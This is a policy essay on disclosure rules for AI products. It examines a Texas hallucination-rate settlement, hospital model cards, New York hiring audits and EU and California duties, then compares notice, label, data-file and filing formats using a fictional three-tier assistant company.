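Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reported that the company had generated more than 5.4 million summaries and advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 percent. It also advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, which is the same rate. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General's Office said that these metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived at least four large hospitals.

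As with any hallucination rate, the figure's meaning depends on what the seller counted. If one summary in 100,000 contains a severe error, about 54 of 5.4 million summaries do. If one statement in 100,000 contains a severe error and each summary has 20 statements, about 1,080 summaries do. A hospital would also want to know how Pieces distinguished severe errors from critical ones, who looked for them, and whether they checked the drafts before or after staff corrected them.

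The rate is also very hard to prove. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one summary in 100,000 contains a severe error, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors, which would take 5,000 hours at one minute each.

Pieces settled without a fine, although Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024). Under the agreement, Pieces must clearly explain in its marketing what each accuracy metric means. The State AG Report adds that Pieces must disclose how it calculated the metrics and any known risk of error. Pieces can instead have an outside auditor substantiate its figures, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*.

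Of these two options, only an audit can show that a figure is wrong. A definition lets a hospital judge whether the figure describes something it cares about, but a company could define "severe" so narrowly that almost nothing qualifies. Even so, a narrow published definition is more useful to a hospital's lawyers than an impressive number with no definition.

The agreement runs for five years, but Texas can cancel it after one year if Pieces asks. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing", that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, and that the state's press release misrepresented the agreement. No court tested either account, and Texas did not publish a corrected rate, so hospitals know only that the state doubted the one Pieces gave. The disclosure duty binds only Pieces, so a competitor can still advertise an unexplained rate until Texas or another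 authority objects.

### The model card in hospital software

American hospitals need federally certified record-keeping software to take part in some Medicare programmes. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the health department, sets the certification rules. Its HTI-1 rule, issued in January 2024, covered predictive tools supplied with certified software, such as a program that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. From January 2025 developers had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each tool and manage its risks.

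Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the main attributes, which included who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was meant for, what data it learned from, how the developer validated it, how well it performed, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it. People in the industry called the list a model card, and the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared it to a nutrition label.

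Developers had a strong incentive to comply. ONC had made decision support part of the basic definition of a certified health record, so software that was not updated by the end of 2024 would no longer meet that definition. ONC did not publish a measure of how complete or accurate the cards were.

In December 2025, ONC proposed dropping the cards, which had been in use for less than a year (Federal Register, 2025). It said it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed any attribute. It had also found no evidence that hospitals had used the cards to remove a bad algorithm or to test one on their own patients. In 2024, ONC had estimated that better choices of sepsis tools alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it now believed these benefits were not appearing.

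ONC's other reasons had less to do with whether the cards worked. President Trump had revoked the executive orders on AI that ONC cited when it adopted the rule. Developers of certified software also complained that they had to publish cards while other companies selling similar tools did not. ONC agreed that it lacked the legal power to treat the two groups alike.

ONC had little evidence about the cards' readers. For the claim that clinicians lacked the time or training to use the cards, it cited a letter from an association of record-software developers, who had an interest in the answer because they bore the cost of the duty. The association sent the letter in April 2025, less than four months after the duty began. ONC could probably have collected better evidence. In the same proposal, it quoted usage counts from developers' test reports for a different feature, including 66 million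 medications that customers of one company, Epic, had reconciled between records. Similar counts of how often people opened the cards would have been far more informative than the absence of published evidence.

ONC finalised the change on October 26, 2026. The final rule removes 14 of the 60 certification requirements, down from 34 in the proposal, but it still removes the 31 attributes and the risk-management duty. ONC estimates that the whole rule will save $1.55 billion. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of those who commented on the cards opposed removing them. Some argued that ONC was counting the wrong readers, because a hospital's buying, governance and safety teams need the card more than a night-shift nurse does.

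That objection is persuasive. A safety team may open a card once, decide not to buy a weak sepsis tool, and so protect every patient who would have been exposed to it. A count of clinicians opening cards during care would not capture that benefit. But the critics had no examples of hospitals making such a decision because of a card, so neither side could show what the duty had achieved.

ONC replied that the safety of algorithms falls under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal rule against discrimination. Nonalgorithmic points out that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review, and advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and ask for them again whenever the model changes. A large hospital group can insist on that, but a small clinic has less bargaining power and a chatbot subscriber has none.

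The government still learns about an AI product's errors when it is the customer. Medicare is running a trial in six states in which AI vendors help decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In the first three months, it sent compliance demands to four of its six vendors over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. Medicare did not announce the demands, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained the records through a lawsuit. In Texas, the software approved 62 percent of requests, and the figure rose to 84 percent after clinicians reviewed them, which means the clinicians approved about 58 percent of the requests that the software had not. Some of that gap may be intended, if the software is meant to leave doubtful cases to people, but patients and doctors could not have learned its size without the lawsuit.

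### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has required audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer that uses software to score or rank applicants must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, post a summary of the results online, and tell applicants in advance that it uses the software. The main figure in the summary is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. If it selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

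An impact ratio does not measure accuracy. A tool that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 but would be useless to the employer.

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, found that few employers had posted on their websites the bias audits required by New York City's Local Law 144. The study could not determine how many of the others were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist a person's judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit on its website might use no such tool, might have concluded that its tool is exempt, or might be ignoring the law.

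The New York State Comptroller's office reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. It had also checked 32 companies and found one that was not complying. The comptroller's auditors checked the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations. When the auditors called the city's information line to ask about hiring tools, staff sent most of the calls to the wrong place.

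Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law, because an applicant who never received a notice doesn't know that software scored the application. Similarly, subscribers don't know to complain when their assistant has silently moved to a cheaper model.

### What developers of general-purpose models must publish

The laws that apply most directly to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google came into force in 2025 and 2026. The EU's AI Act requires developers to document their models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for meeting this requirement, which includes a standard documentation form. California has one law on training data, AB 2013, and another on the most powerful models, SB 53.

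| Duty | What the developer discloses | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| EU documentation form | Size, design, inputs and outputs, permitted uses, training process, energy use | The EU's AI Office and national authorities on request; in part, firms that build on the model |
| EU training-data summary | Kinds of data and main sources, in a set template | The public |
| California AB 2013 | A high-level summary of training datasets, in any format | The public |
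| California SB 53 | A report for each new frontier model, with its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions; from the largest developers, also a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments | The public |

None of these duties would require OpenAI to tell ChatGPT subscribers how often the free plan is wrong. They apply to models, not plans, and SB 53 requires a new report only when a developer releases a new model or substantially modifies an existing one. OpenAI's cut to GPT-5.2's thinking time would probably not have counted as a substantial modification.

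Most large developers signed the EU code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. Meta must still obey the AI Act but has to show its compliance in some other way. Outsiders can't easily measure how well the signatories comply, because the form goes to officials and business customers, and the code only encourages signatories to consider making it public.

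Compliance with AB 2013 is easier to see but harder to judge. OpenAI and Anthropic both posted summaries, which mostly describe broad types of source such as public web pages and licensed material. The law asks for little more than that. Shen, Liu and colleagues found in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) that the law names no agency to enforce it, sets no standard format and provides for no audits. The state's attorney general would probably have to use California's general law on unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A company with four models would owe at most $10,000 if a court counted one violation per model. A company that breaches the AI Act's transparency rules can be fined €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, which is €300 million for a company with sales of €10 billion.

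SB 53 carries larger penalties, up to $1 million per violation, and has already produced a dispute. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a programming model without safeguards promised in its published framework. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had complied. The accusation may be wrong, but the group could make it only because OpenAI had published its commitments.

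The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures public disclosure more broadly. It scores developers on 100 indicators, including ones on training data, computing power, testing and a model's effects after release. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The average fell partly because the 2025 edition revised many indicators and added companies that disclose little. Even so, the scores don't show developers becoming more open on their own as the industry matures. The 2025 edition came out just before the California laws took effect, so later editions could show whether those laws made a difference.

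### Three ways that disclosure rules fail

Shen and colleagues argue that laws on AI training data fail in three recurring ways, which they call the specification, enforcement and impact gaps. The hospital and hiring rules are a good test of whether their argument holds beyond training data.

A rule has a specification gap when the information it requires can't serve the rule's purpose. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether their training data includes copyrighted material, but a general yes doesn't tell a novelist whether a company used a particular book. Finding out would take what Shen and colleagues call membership access, a way to submit a text and learn whether it was in the training data, and no current law requires that. The same gap affects published accuracy scores, because no law yet requires developers to show that a model did not train on the test questions.

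New York's audits have this gap too. An applicant who wants to know whether the software judged fairly and competently gets only a ratio of selection rates. The Pieces settlement avoids the gap because Texas required the company to explain what its accuracy figure meant, which is what hospitals needed to know.

The enforcement gap is the difference between what disclosure rules require and what companies do. Shen and colleagues take their evidence from nutrition labels, which advocates of AI transparency often cite as a model. In 1994 the FDA tested random samples of food and found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the agriculture department later stopped random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. American consumers have no federal right to sue over a food label, so competitors do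 much of the policing, as when the juice maker POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over a drink sold as pomegranate juice.

New York's hiring law fits this account closely, but the hospital model cards don't, because developers needed certification to sell their software and so had good reason to comply. Attaching a disclosure duty to something the seller already needs may therefore work better than waiting for complaints. For example, a government buying AI subscriptions for its own staff could refuse any plan whose error rate the seller won't report.

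Disclosure can also expose a company to other legal claims, which Shen and colleagues consider a strong reason not to comply with AB 2013. A developer that admits to training on copyrighted books may invite a lawsuit that costs far more than the $2,500 penalty for not disclosing. Publishing an honest error rate carries a similar but smaller risk.

Disclosure rules for training data are unusually hard to enforce, though. A regulator can seldom tell what went into a finished model by questioning it and would usually need the developer's files, but it can test accuracy from outside. The enforcement gap should therefore be easier to close for an error rate than for a data summary, if someone pays for the testing. Shen and colleagues would give one agency the main responsibility and enough money to carry it out, with penalties that match the scale of the violation. The AI Act meets that standard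 much better than AB 2013 does.

Even a useful and accurate disclosure does not close the impact gap on its own. Buyers must understand it and have a better product to switch to, and the seller must respond by improving the product instead of the paperwork. If every good model was trained on copyrighted text, a customer who objects has no good alternative. Buyers of AI plans have more choice on accuracy, because competing assistants and tiers differ in how often they are wrong.

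Sellers may also respond in ways lawmakers did not want. After the United States made food companies declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because declaring sesame is less risky for a company than missing a trace of it. An AI company could similarly protect itself by stating that any of its models may answer any request, which would be true but give the buyer no useful information.

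The hospital cards are the clearest case of an impact gap, if ONC was right that nobody used them. The FCC gave a similar reason for dropping the data files for broadband labels. But ONC had not asked anyone to count how often the cards were used, so they may have had an impact that went unmeasured. A regulator that wants a duty on AI sellers to survive a change of government should collect evidence of its use from the first day, and look for it among the people who can act on the information. According to Shen and colleagues, these are often journalists, academics and nonprofit groups, who can turn a technical disclosure into advice that ordinary buyers will read.

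## Disclosure formats for model tiers compared

Lawmakers could make a company disclose the same facts in a one-line warning, a label, an email or a confidential file, and the format largely determines who sees them. This section compares the options using a fictional company, Alder, that sells an assistant in three tiers. All of Alder's figures are also fictional.

| | Free | Standard | Premium |
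|---|---|---|---|
| Price a month | $0 | $20 | $100 |
| Usual model | Alder Small | Alder Medium | Alder Large |
| Reasoning effort | Low | Medium | High |
| Longest document | 20 pages | 200 pages | 1,000 pages |
| Fallback | None | To Small after 60 messages a day | To Medium when a safety check stops a request |

### Notices beside the answers

The easiest format to adopt is a permanent line under the chat box that reads "Alder can make mistakes. Check important answers." The line is the same on every tier, like the banner DeepSeek promised the Italian competition authority, so it can't help anyone choose between tiers. It may help newcomers who assume the assistant is as reliable as a reference book, but most people will soon stop noticing it. Alder doesn't need to game this requirement, because it can add the line and change nothing else. It could also cite the warning in its defence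 when a customer complains about a wrong answer.

An identity notice names the model and settings under each answer, such as "Alder Medium, medium reasoning effort". If a safety check stopped a Premium subscriber's request, the notice would read, "Alder Medium wrote this answer. A safety check stopped Alder Large." Developers, experienced subscribers and anyone gathering evidence for a complaint would use it. Many other people would not know whether Alder Medium is a good model.

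Repetition would also make the notice less effective. A Premium subscriber who sends 40 messages a day would see 1,200 notices a month. If two messages a day fall back, 1,140 of those notices only confirm that Alder delivered what the subscriber bought. A better rule would require a small model name under every answer and a conspicuous notice only on the 60 that fall back. *Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose* (Office of Rep. Seth Magaziner, 2026) describes a similar approach to advertising, in which chatbots and AI search engines would have to disclose when paid arrangements influence a response.

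The U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026), which Brian Schatz, John Curtis and Mark Warner introduced in June, is the closest bill to an identity notice. Music Business Worldwide's *US senators revive bill that would force AI-generated audio, video and images* (2026) reports that it would require a visible disclosure on AI-generated content and a machine-readable record of the system used and the time of creation. The bill is meant to help people tell synthetic media from real media, so naming the system only as "Alder" might be enough to comply. A rule about tiers would have to define the system as the exact model and its settings.

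Even then, Alder could keep the label "medium reasoning effort" and reduce the effort it stands for without disclosing the change. A regulator would need Alder's routing logs to catch this.

### An email when the model changes

Suppose Alder replaces the model behind the Standard plan. A change notice with a right to cancel would reach subscribers by email:

> On January 15, the Standard plan will move from Alder Medium 3 to Alder Medium 4. The new model completes more programming tasks. On health questions it gives about 8 faulty answers in 100, up from 5. If you cancel by February 14, we will refund the unused part of your payment.

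Email notice helps people who have paid for a year the most. Many subscribers will not open the email, and some who read it will decide that leaving is too much trouble. But the email still gives journalists and consumer groups a dated record.

In the EU, Article 19 of the Digital Content Directive already requires much of this. American law has no equivalent for changes to a plan someone has bought.

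Alder could avoid sending the notice by making the service worse in small steps. Suppose it cuts thinking time four times, and each cut adds one faulty answer per 100 health questions, raising the total from 5 to 9. Alder could call each cut minor, and a test with 1,000 questions would seldom detect any single one, though it would easily detect the whole rise. A rule should compare today's service with the one the subscriber first paid for, not with last month's. Alder could also announce every trivial update so that subscribers learn to delete its emails, which is a reason to require the email only for changes above a set size.

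### A label on the plan page

A label of accuracy ranges would appear beside the prices, where people choose a plan.

| Faulty answers in every 100 | Free | Standard | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | 7 to 11 | 4 to 6 | 3 to 5 |
| Questions about a 100-page contract | Too long for this plan | 10 to 14 | 5 to 7 |
| Programming tasks | 42 to 48 | 22 to 28 | 13 to 17 |
| Health questions it declined to answer, per 100 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

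*Tested in November 2026, in English, at each plan's normal settings, with 1,000 new questions for each task.*

The ranges show how much the result could vary by chance. The Standard plan got 50 of 1,000 health questions wrong, or 5 in 100, and another 1,000 questions of the same kind would usually give 4 to 6 wrong answers per 100. That range overlaps with Premium's, so someone who mainly asks about health has no clear reason to pay $80 more, while a lawyer who reads long contracts does.

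The last row shows whether Alder has lowered an error rate by declining difficult questions. Without it, Premium would look at least slightly better than Standard on every task, but a buyer can use the row to work out that Standard answered 92 of 100 health questions correctly and Premium 90.

The label would have to be short, with compulsory rows. Bogucka and colleagues cite a study in which people without technical training understood short AI model cards better than long ones, although they trusted the short ones slightly less. The same paper cites a study of Hugging Face model cards, which found that developers tended to fill in the training details and neglect the test results. If the format were optional, Alder would probably leave out the contract row, where its Standard plan does badly.

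Checking the label would take new questions, sent through ordinary accounts. Some buyers would still compare only prices.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) is the federal bill that comes closest to a label. Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced it in March, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee. It would give the FTC a year to write rules requiring large developers to publish each model's version, release date, intended purposes, limitations and past edits. Developers would also have to publish benchmark results and explain the model's precautions on subjects where wrong answers are risky, such as medicine, loans and hiring. The information would appear in a consumer-friendly form on the company's website and in a machine-readable form on the FTC's.

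The bill would let the FTC write rules through the ordinary procedure instead of the slower one in the Magnuson-Moss Act. Breaking those rules would count as breaking an FTC trade rule, which already exposes a knowing violator to fines for a first offence and lets the FTC seek refunds. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the bill relies on these existing powers and creates no new penalties.

But the bill covers models rather than the plans that subscribers buy, so Alder could publish the results of Alder Large at high effort without telling Standard subscribers how their own plan performs. The bill also lets the FTC accept information that a company publishes inside a longer document such as a system card. That saves developers work, but few buyers would find a figure there. Under another clause, a model still counts as a foundation model when its developer adds safeguards, so a company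 cannot escape the law by adding a filter. But the clause may also let a company treat Claude Mythos and Claude Fable as one model with one set of scores, even though Fable sometimes hands work to a weaker model.

A Senate proposal is less specific about buyers. In December 2025, senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, James Lankford and Chris Coons wrote to eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, after reports that chatbots had encouraged children to harm themselves, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *Sen. Britt signs onto letters demanding improved transparency from AI companies* (2025). In a letter published by Britt's office, the senators called model and system cards "the closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models" and asked companies to keep monitoring their models' performance and to disclose new developments that affect security and user safety.

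In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that the same four senators had a bill that would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements on certain AI companies. Targeted News Service calls it the AI Systems Transparency Act. Judging by their letters, the senators care more about harm to users than about how a cheap plan compares with an expensive one. Their comparison of system cards to nutrition labels is also generous, since system cards are closer to laboratory reports.

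### A file that software can read

For developers, corporate purchasers and software agents, Alder could publish the same facts as a short data file for each plan:

```
{
  "plan": "Alder Standard",
  "model_id": "alder-medium-3",
  "reasoning_effort": "medium",
  "fallback": {"model_id": "alder-small-3", "after_messages_per_day": 60},
  "max_pages": 200,
  "faulty_per_100": {"health": [4, 6], "contracts": [10, 14], "programming": [22, 28]},
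  "tested": "2026-11",
  "last_changed": "2026-08-03"
}
```

The file can cover all five kinds of information at almost no extra cost once Alder has the figures for its label. A purchasing department could load ten sellers' files into a spreadsheet and reject every plan above a chosen error rate. An agent could do the same, but one that looks only for the lowest price would ignore the accuracy fields.

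Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) make the fullest proposal of this kind in *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*. ISO publishes international technical standards. They want every AI system to have a "risk manifest", a signed file in a standard format, so that regulators in different countries can read the same evidence and apply their own rules to it. The fields include the system's version and developer, intended use, training data, accuracy, known failures, energy use and classification under laws such as the EU AI Act.

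Wasi and colleagues focus on bias, energy use and the origin of data. Their short example, for a hospital triage tool, includes two bias scores, the carbon emissions from training and a warning that nobody has validated the tool for children, but no error rate. Omnissa, a software company, already publishes AI labels that list the model type, the provider and the data sources. Most buyers would first want to know how often the product is wrong, so a manifest for AI plans would need different priorities.

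A digital signature on the file proves that nobody has altered the figures since the seller signed them, but not that the figures were true. Wasi and colleagues acknowledge this and propose that independent auditors repeat the tests on the same questions, which the file would identify by a digital fingerprint. This would expose an invented score, but if a developer had trained its model on those questions, the auditor would get the same inflated score. The proposal deals with that problem better through spot checks on the live service and by withdrawing a product's certificate when its performance in use drifts from the certified figures.

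Governments could require the file without a new law on AI. Wasi and colleagues point to the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a program. It spread after a US executive order and government purchasing rules made suppliers provide it. An agency buying thousands of Alder seats could likewise require Alder to provide the file. If Alder published one file for everyone, smaller buyers would benefit too, and anyone could compare it with the plan page to check whether Alder gave software more flattering figures than it gave people.

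### A confidential filing with test access

Alder could also report to a regulator instead of the public. Its filing for one month might read:

> Standard subscribers sent 10 million requests in November. Alder Medium answered 82 percent at medium effort and, during heavy demand, 7 percent at low effort. Alder Small answered the other 11 percent, which came from subscribers who had already sent 60 messages that day.

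The filing would contain facts that no subscriber could discover. If every Alder Medium answer carried the notice "medium reasoning effort", that notice was false for 700,000 answers.

Buyers would not read the filing, so it is useful only if officials do. Officials would also need accounts for testing, and some subscriptions bought anonymously in case Alder gives the test accounts better service. Suppose they ask 1,000 questions through each kind of account, and 5% of the answers are faulty on the test accounts and 8% on the anonymous ones. If both kinds got the same service, a gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 100 such tests.

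The FTC can already demand such information in an inquiry, but it has no standing programme for monthly filings. Senators have debated a similar power for safety, which would let the commerce secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory, independent audits of AI models. They argued that the companies' voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow.

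These proposals are about catastrophic risks, and an inspector looking for dangerous abilities doesn't need to test the free plan. But the main expense, whether inspecting for dangerous abilities or comparing tiers, is probably getting skilled people and secure access inside the company. Once a regulator has both, comparing the tiers would add relatively little cost.

### A ban on borrowed results

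A regulator could forbid sellers from advertising one tier with another tier's results. Alder's plan page, for example, could not print "Alder completes 85 of 100 programming tasks" beside the $20 price, because that is Premium's result. Alder could instead write "Standard completes 75 of 100 programming tasks" or leave the figure out.

The ban protects people who read only the advertisement, since they don't have to notice or interpret a disclosure. To check a claim, the regulator would ask Alder for its evidence and repeat the test on the plan in question.

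Existing law supports most of this. Sayyed lists four recent FTC cases over claims about what AI products could do, involving Workado's text detector, DoNotPay's "robot lawyer", IntelliVision's facial recognition software and Evolv's security scanners. The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) adds that, under the FTC's draft statement on accuracy, understating a system's error rate could be deceptive. In the EU, Article 6 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers misleading use of test results.

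The simplest way for Alder to get around the ban is to say nothing, or to use vague praise such as "our smartest assistant yet". It could also publish the score of 85 in a launch post that names no plan and let readers assume it applies to their own. The ban would work better if sellers had to name the tier and effort setting whenever they publish a score under a product name that several tiers share.

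### The formats side by side

| Format | What it covers | Who would use it | How buyers miss it | How Alder could game it | What checking takes | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Accuracy, with no figure | Newcomers | They stop noticing it | Print it and change nothing | A look at the screen | Consumer law on omissions, as in Italy |
| Identity notice | Identity; limits when a fallback occurs | Developers, experienced subscribers | The name means nothing to them | Cut the effort behind the name | Routing logs | Section 5 or EU consumer law if the seller promised a model; otherwise a new law |
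| Change notice | Change over time | People who paid in advance | They don't open the email | Make many small cuts | Dated records, repeated tests | Article 19 in the EU; a new law in the US |
| Accuracy label | Capability, accuracy, some limits | People choosing a plan | They compare only prices | Decline hard questions; train for the test | New questions through ordinary accounts | A new law in the US; untested under EU consumer law |
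| Data file | All five, if it has the fields | Developers, purchasers, agents | Their software sorts by price | Give software better figures than people | Comparison with the plan page, plus the label's tests | Government purchasing terms |
| Confidential filing | All five | Regulators | Officials leave it unread | Treat test accounts better | Logs and anonymous subscriptions | FTC inquiries; in the EU, model test results on request |
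| Ban on borrowed results | Capability and accuracy, where advertised | Anyone who sees an advertisement | They have nothing to read | Publish no figures | The seller's evidence, a repeat test | Section 5; Article 6 in the EU |

The label is the only format here that would show ordinary buyers how often each tier is wrong while they are choosing, but it is also the hardest to produce and to defend in court. The ban is cheap and mostly rests on existing law, but it can't make a company disclose anything. Using both would address the main weakness of each, because the label would force Alder to publish a figure and the ban would stop it from advertising a better one.

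Several of the other formats depend on the tests behind the label. The change notice can give "8 in 100, up from 5" only if Alder has measured both models in the same way, and the data file would contain little about quality without those tests. The identity notice and the filing don't need a test, since both come from records that Alder already keeps. They work best together, because the filing lets an official check whether the notices were true.

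The general warning is easy to provide, but the other formats would serve almost all of its purposes better. Given the choice, a company would print a warning rather than publish an error rate, so a law should not count the warning as compliance.

### Cost, and the problem of small firms

Alder's label needs about 8,000 marked answers, since the Free plan can't attempt the contract questions. If marking costs $5 an answer, each round of tests costs $40,000, and testing quarterly costs $160,000 a year. With a million Standard subscribers, Alder would spend less than 0.1 percent of its revenue from that plan. A rival with 2,000 subscribers at the same price would spend a third of its revenue on the same tests. An expensive label could therefore protect Alder from competition.

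Companies also want one federal guideline in place of several state ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*. On safety, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies want Congress to set a minimum that states can add to. Both positions are reasonable, the first for disclosure labels and the second for safety rules. A label is useful mainly because every seller fills in the same rows, so fifty versions would defeat its purpose. States could still enforce a common federal label.

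The House bill would give small and new businesses a template, advice from a qualified expert and one three-month grace period without penalties. This would help with paperwork but not with the cost of 8,000 marked answers. It would be better to require the accuracy label only above a certain size. One of the bill's thresholds is more than 10 million monthly users.

Small sellers should still face some requirements, because the clearest evidence of model substitution concerns obscure resellers like those Zhang and colleagues tested. An identity notice costs a small host very little, since its servers already record which model they run. The ban on borrowed results affects only companies that advertise a score.

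The House bill handles this less well. A company that builds on another developer's model would link to that developer's disclosures and report any significant change it made. Unless the FTC treated a cut in reasoning as a significant change, the resellers whose version of Gemini failed most of the medical questions could have just linked to Google's page, where a buyer would find results for a much better service. The bill also exempts any "fully open-source" model without defining the phrase, so a host that sold a heavily compressed copy of one might not have to disclose anything to its customers.

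### Stale figures and false precision

Sellers change their models so often that a label printed in November can be wrong by January. To address the general complaint that standards lag behind technology, Wasi and colleagues separate a stable core from modules that change faster. They suggest major revisions every few years, which would suit a data file's field names but would be much too slow for the test questions.

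A regulator could tie each result to one model and one effort setting. When Alder changed either, it would remove the old figure and could show its own provisional result, clearly marked, for 30 days while an independent tester finished. If Alder changed models four times a year, visitors would see a provisional figure about one day in three. That is a weakness, but they would still learn more than they do from the current plan pages.

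The objection about false precision is harder to answer. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, accuses the FTC of misunderstanding what "accurate" means for an AI system. The criticism concerns the FTC's draft statement, but it applies at least as strongly to a label. The same assistant can be reliable on drug interactions and very poor on questions with a false premise, so a row called "health questions" combines many different abilities into one number. The ranges don't solve this, because they show how much the score might vary with another thousand questions of the same kind, and a patient's questions may be of a different kind.

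The label therefore poorly predicts how often Alder will mislead any one person. It ranks the tiers more reliably, because all three answer the same questions. Rankings can stay the same when the test changes, even if scores don't. Suzgun and colleagues found this with their news questions, but that was one experiment on one subject, so the label should state the task and the test in plain words and leave out any overall grade.

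### Safety measures and compelled speech

A company may fear that disclosure will help people break its safeguards, which was Anthropic's reason for hiding a safeguard in Fable. Publishing fallback rates by subject would also show attackers where the checks are tightest. The company can use the notice to tell users that a switch happened and which model answered, and the confidential filing to tell the regulator what triggers the switch.

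The House bill would let companies redact details to protect cybersecurity, public safety or national security if they briefly identify and justify each redaction. Under such a rule, Anthropic could have kept secret how Fable's hidden safeguard worked but would have had to reveal that it was withholding something. That is a sensible minimum for the public documents, though it would not tell users when the safeguard had weakened one of their answers.

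Compelled speech is the strongest legal objection in the United States, but it applies to some formats more than others. The ban on borrowed results compels no statement, and American courts do not protect misleading advertising. An identity notice requires the seller to state only a plain fact about its own product. The accuracy label is easier to challenge because it would make Alder print the result of a government-chosen test on its own sales page. Alder could sincerely believe that the test is unfair and that a lower score than a rival's would mislead customers. It could also cite *NIFLA v Becerra* if the rule were burdensome and the government had only a theory that buyers were being misled.

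A regulator could reduce this risk by wording the label as a dated result on a named test and letting Alder add a comment. It could avoid most of the problem by buying the plans, running the tests and publishing the scores itself. Alder would then not have to say anything, and small firms would not have to pay for testing. The scores could go on the central FTC page that the House bill already calls for, which would carry machine-readable information about each model. Fewer people would see scores there than on Alder's plan page, but review sites and shopping software could copy them to the places where people choose, as Yelp did with San Francisco's restaurant scores.
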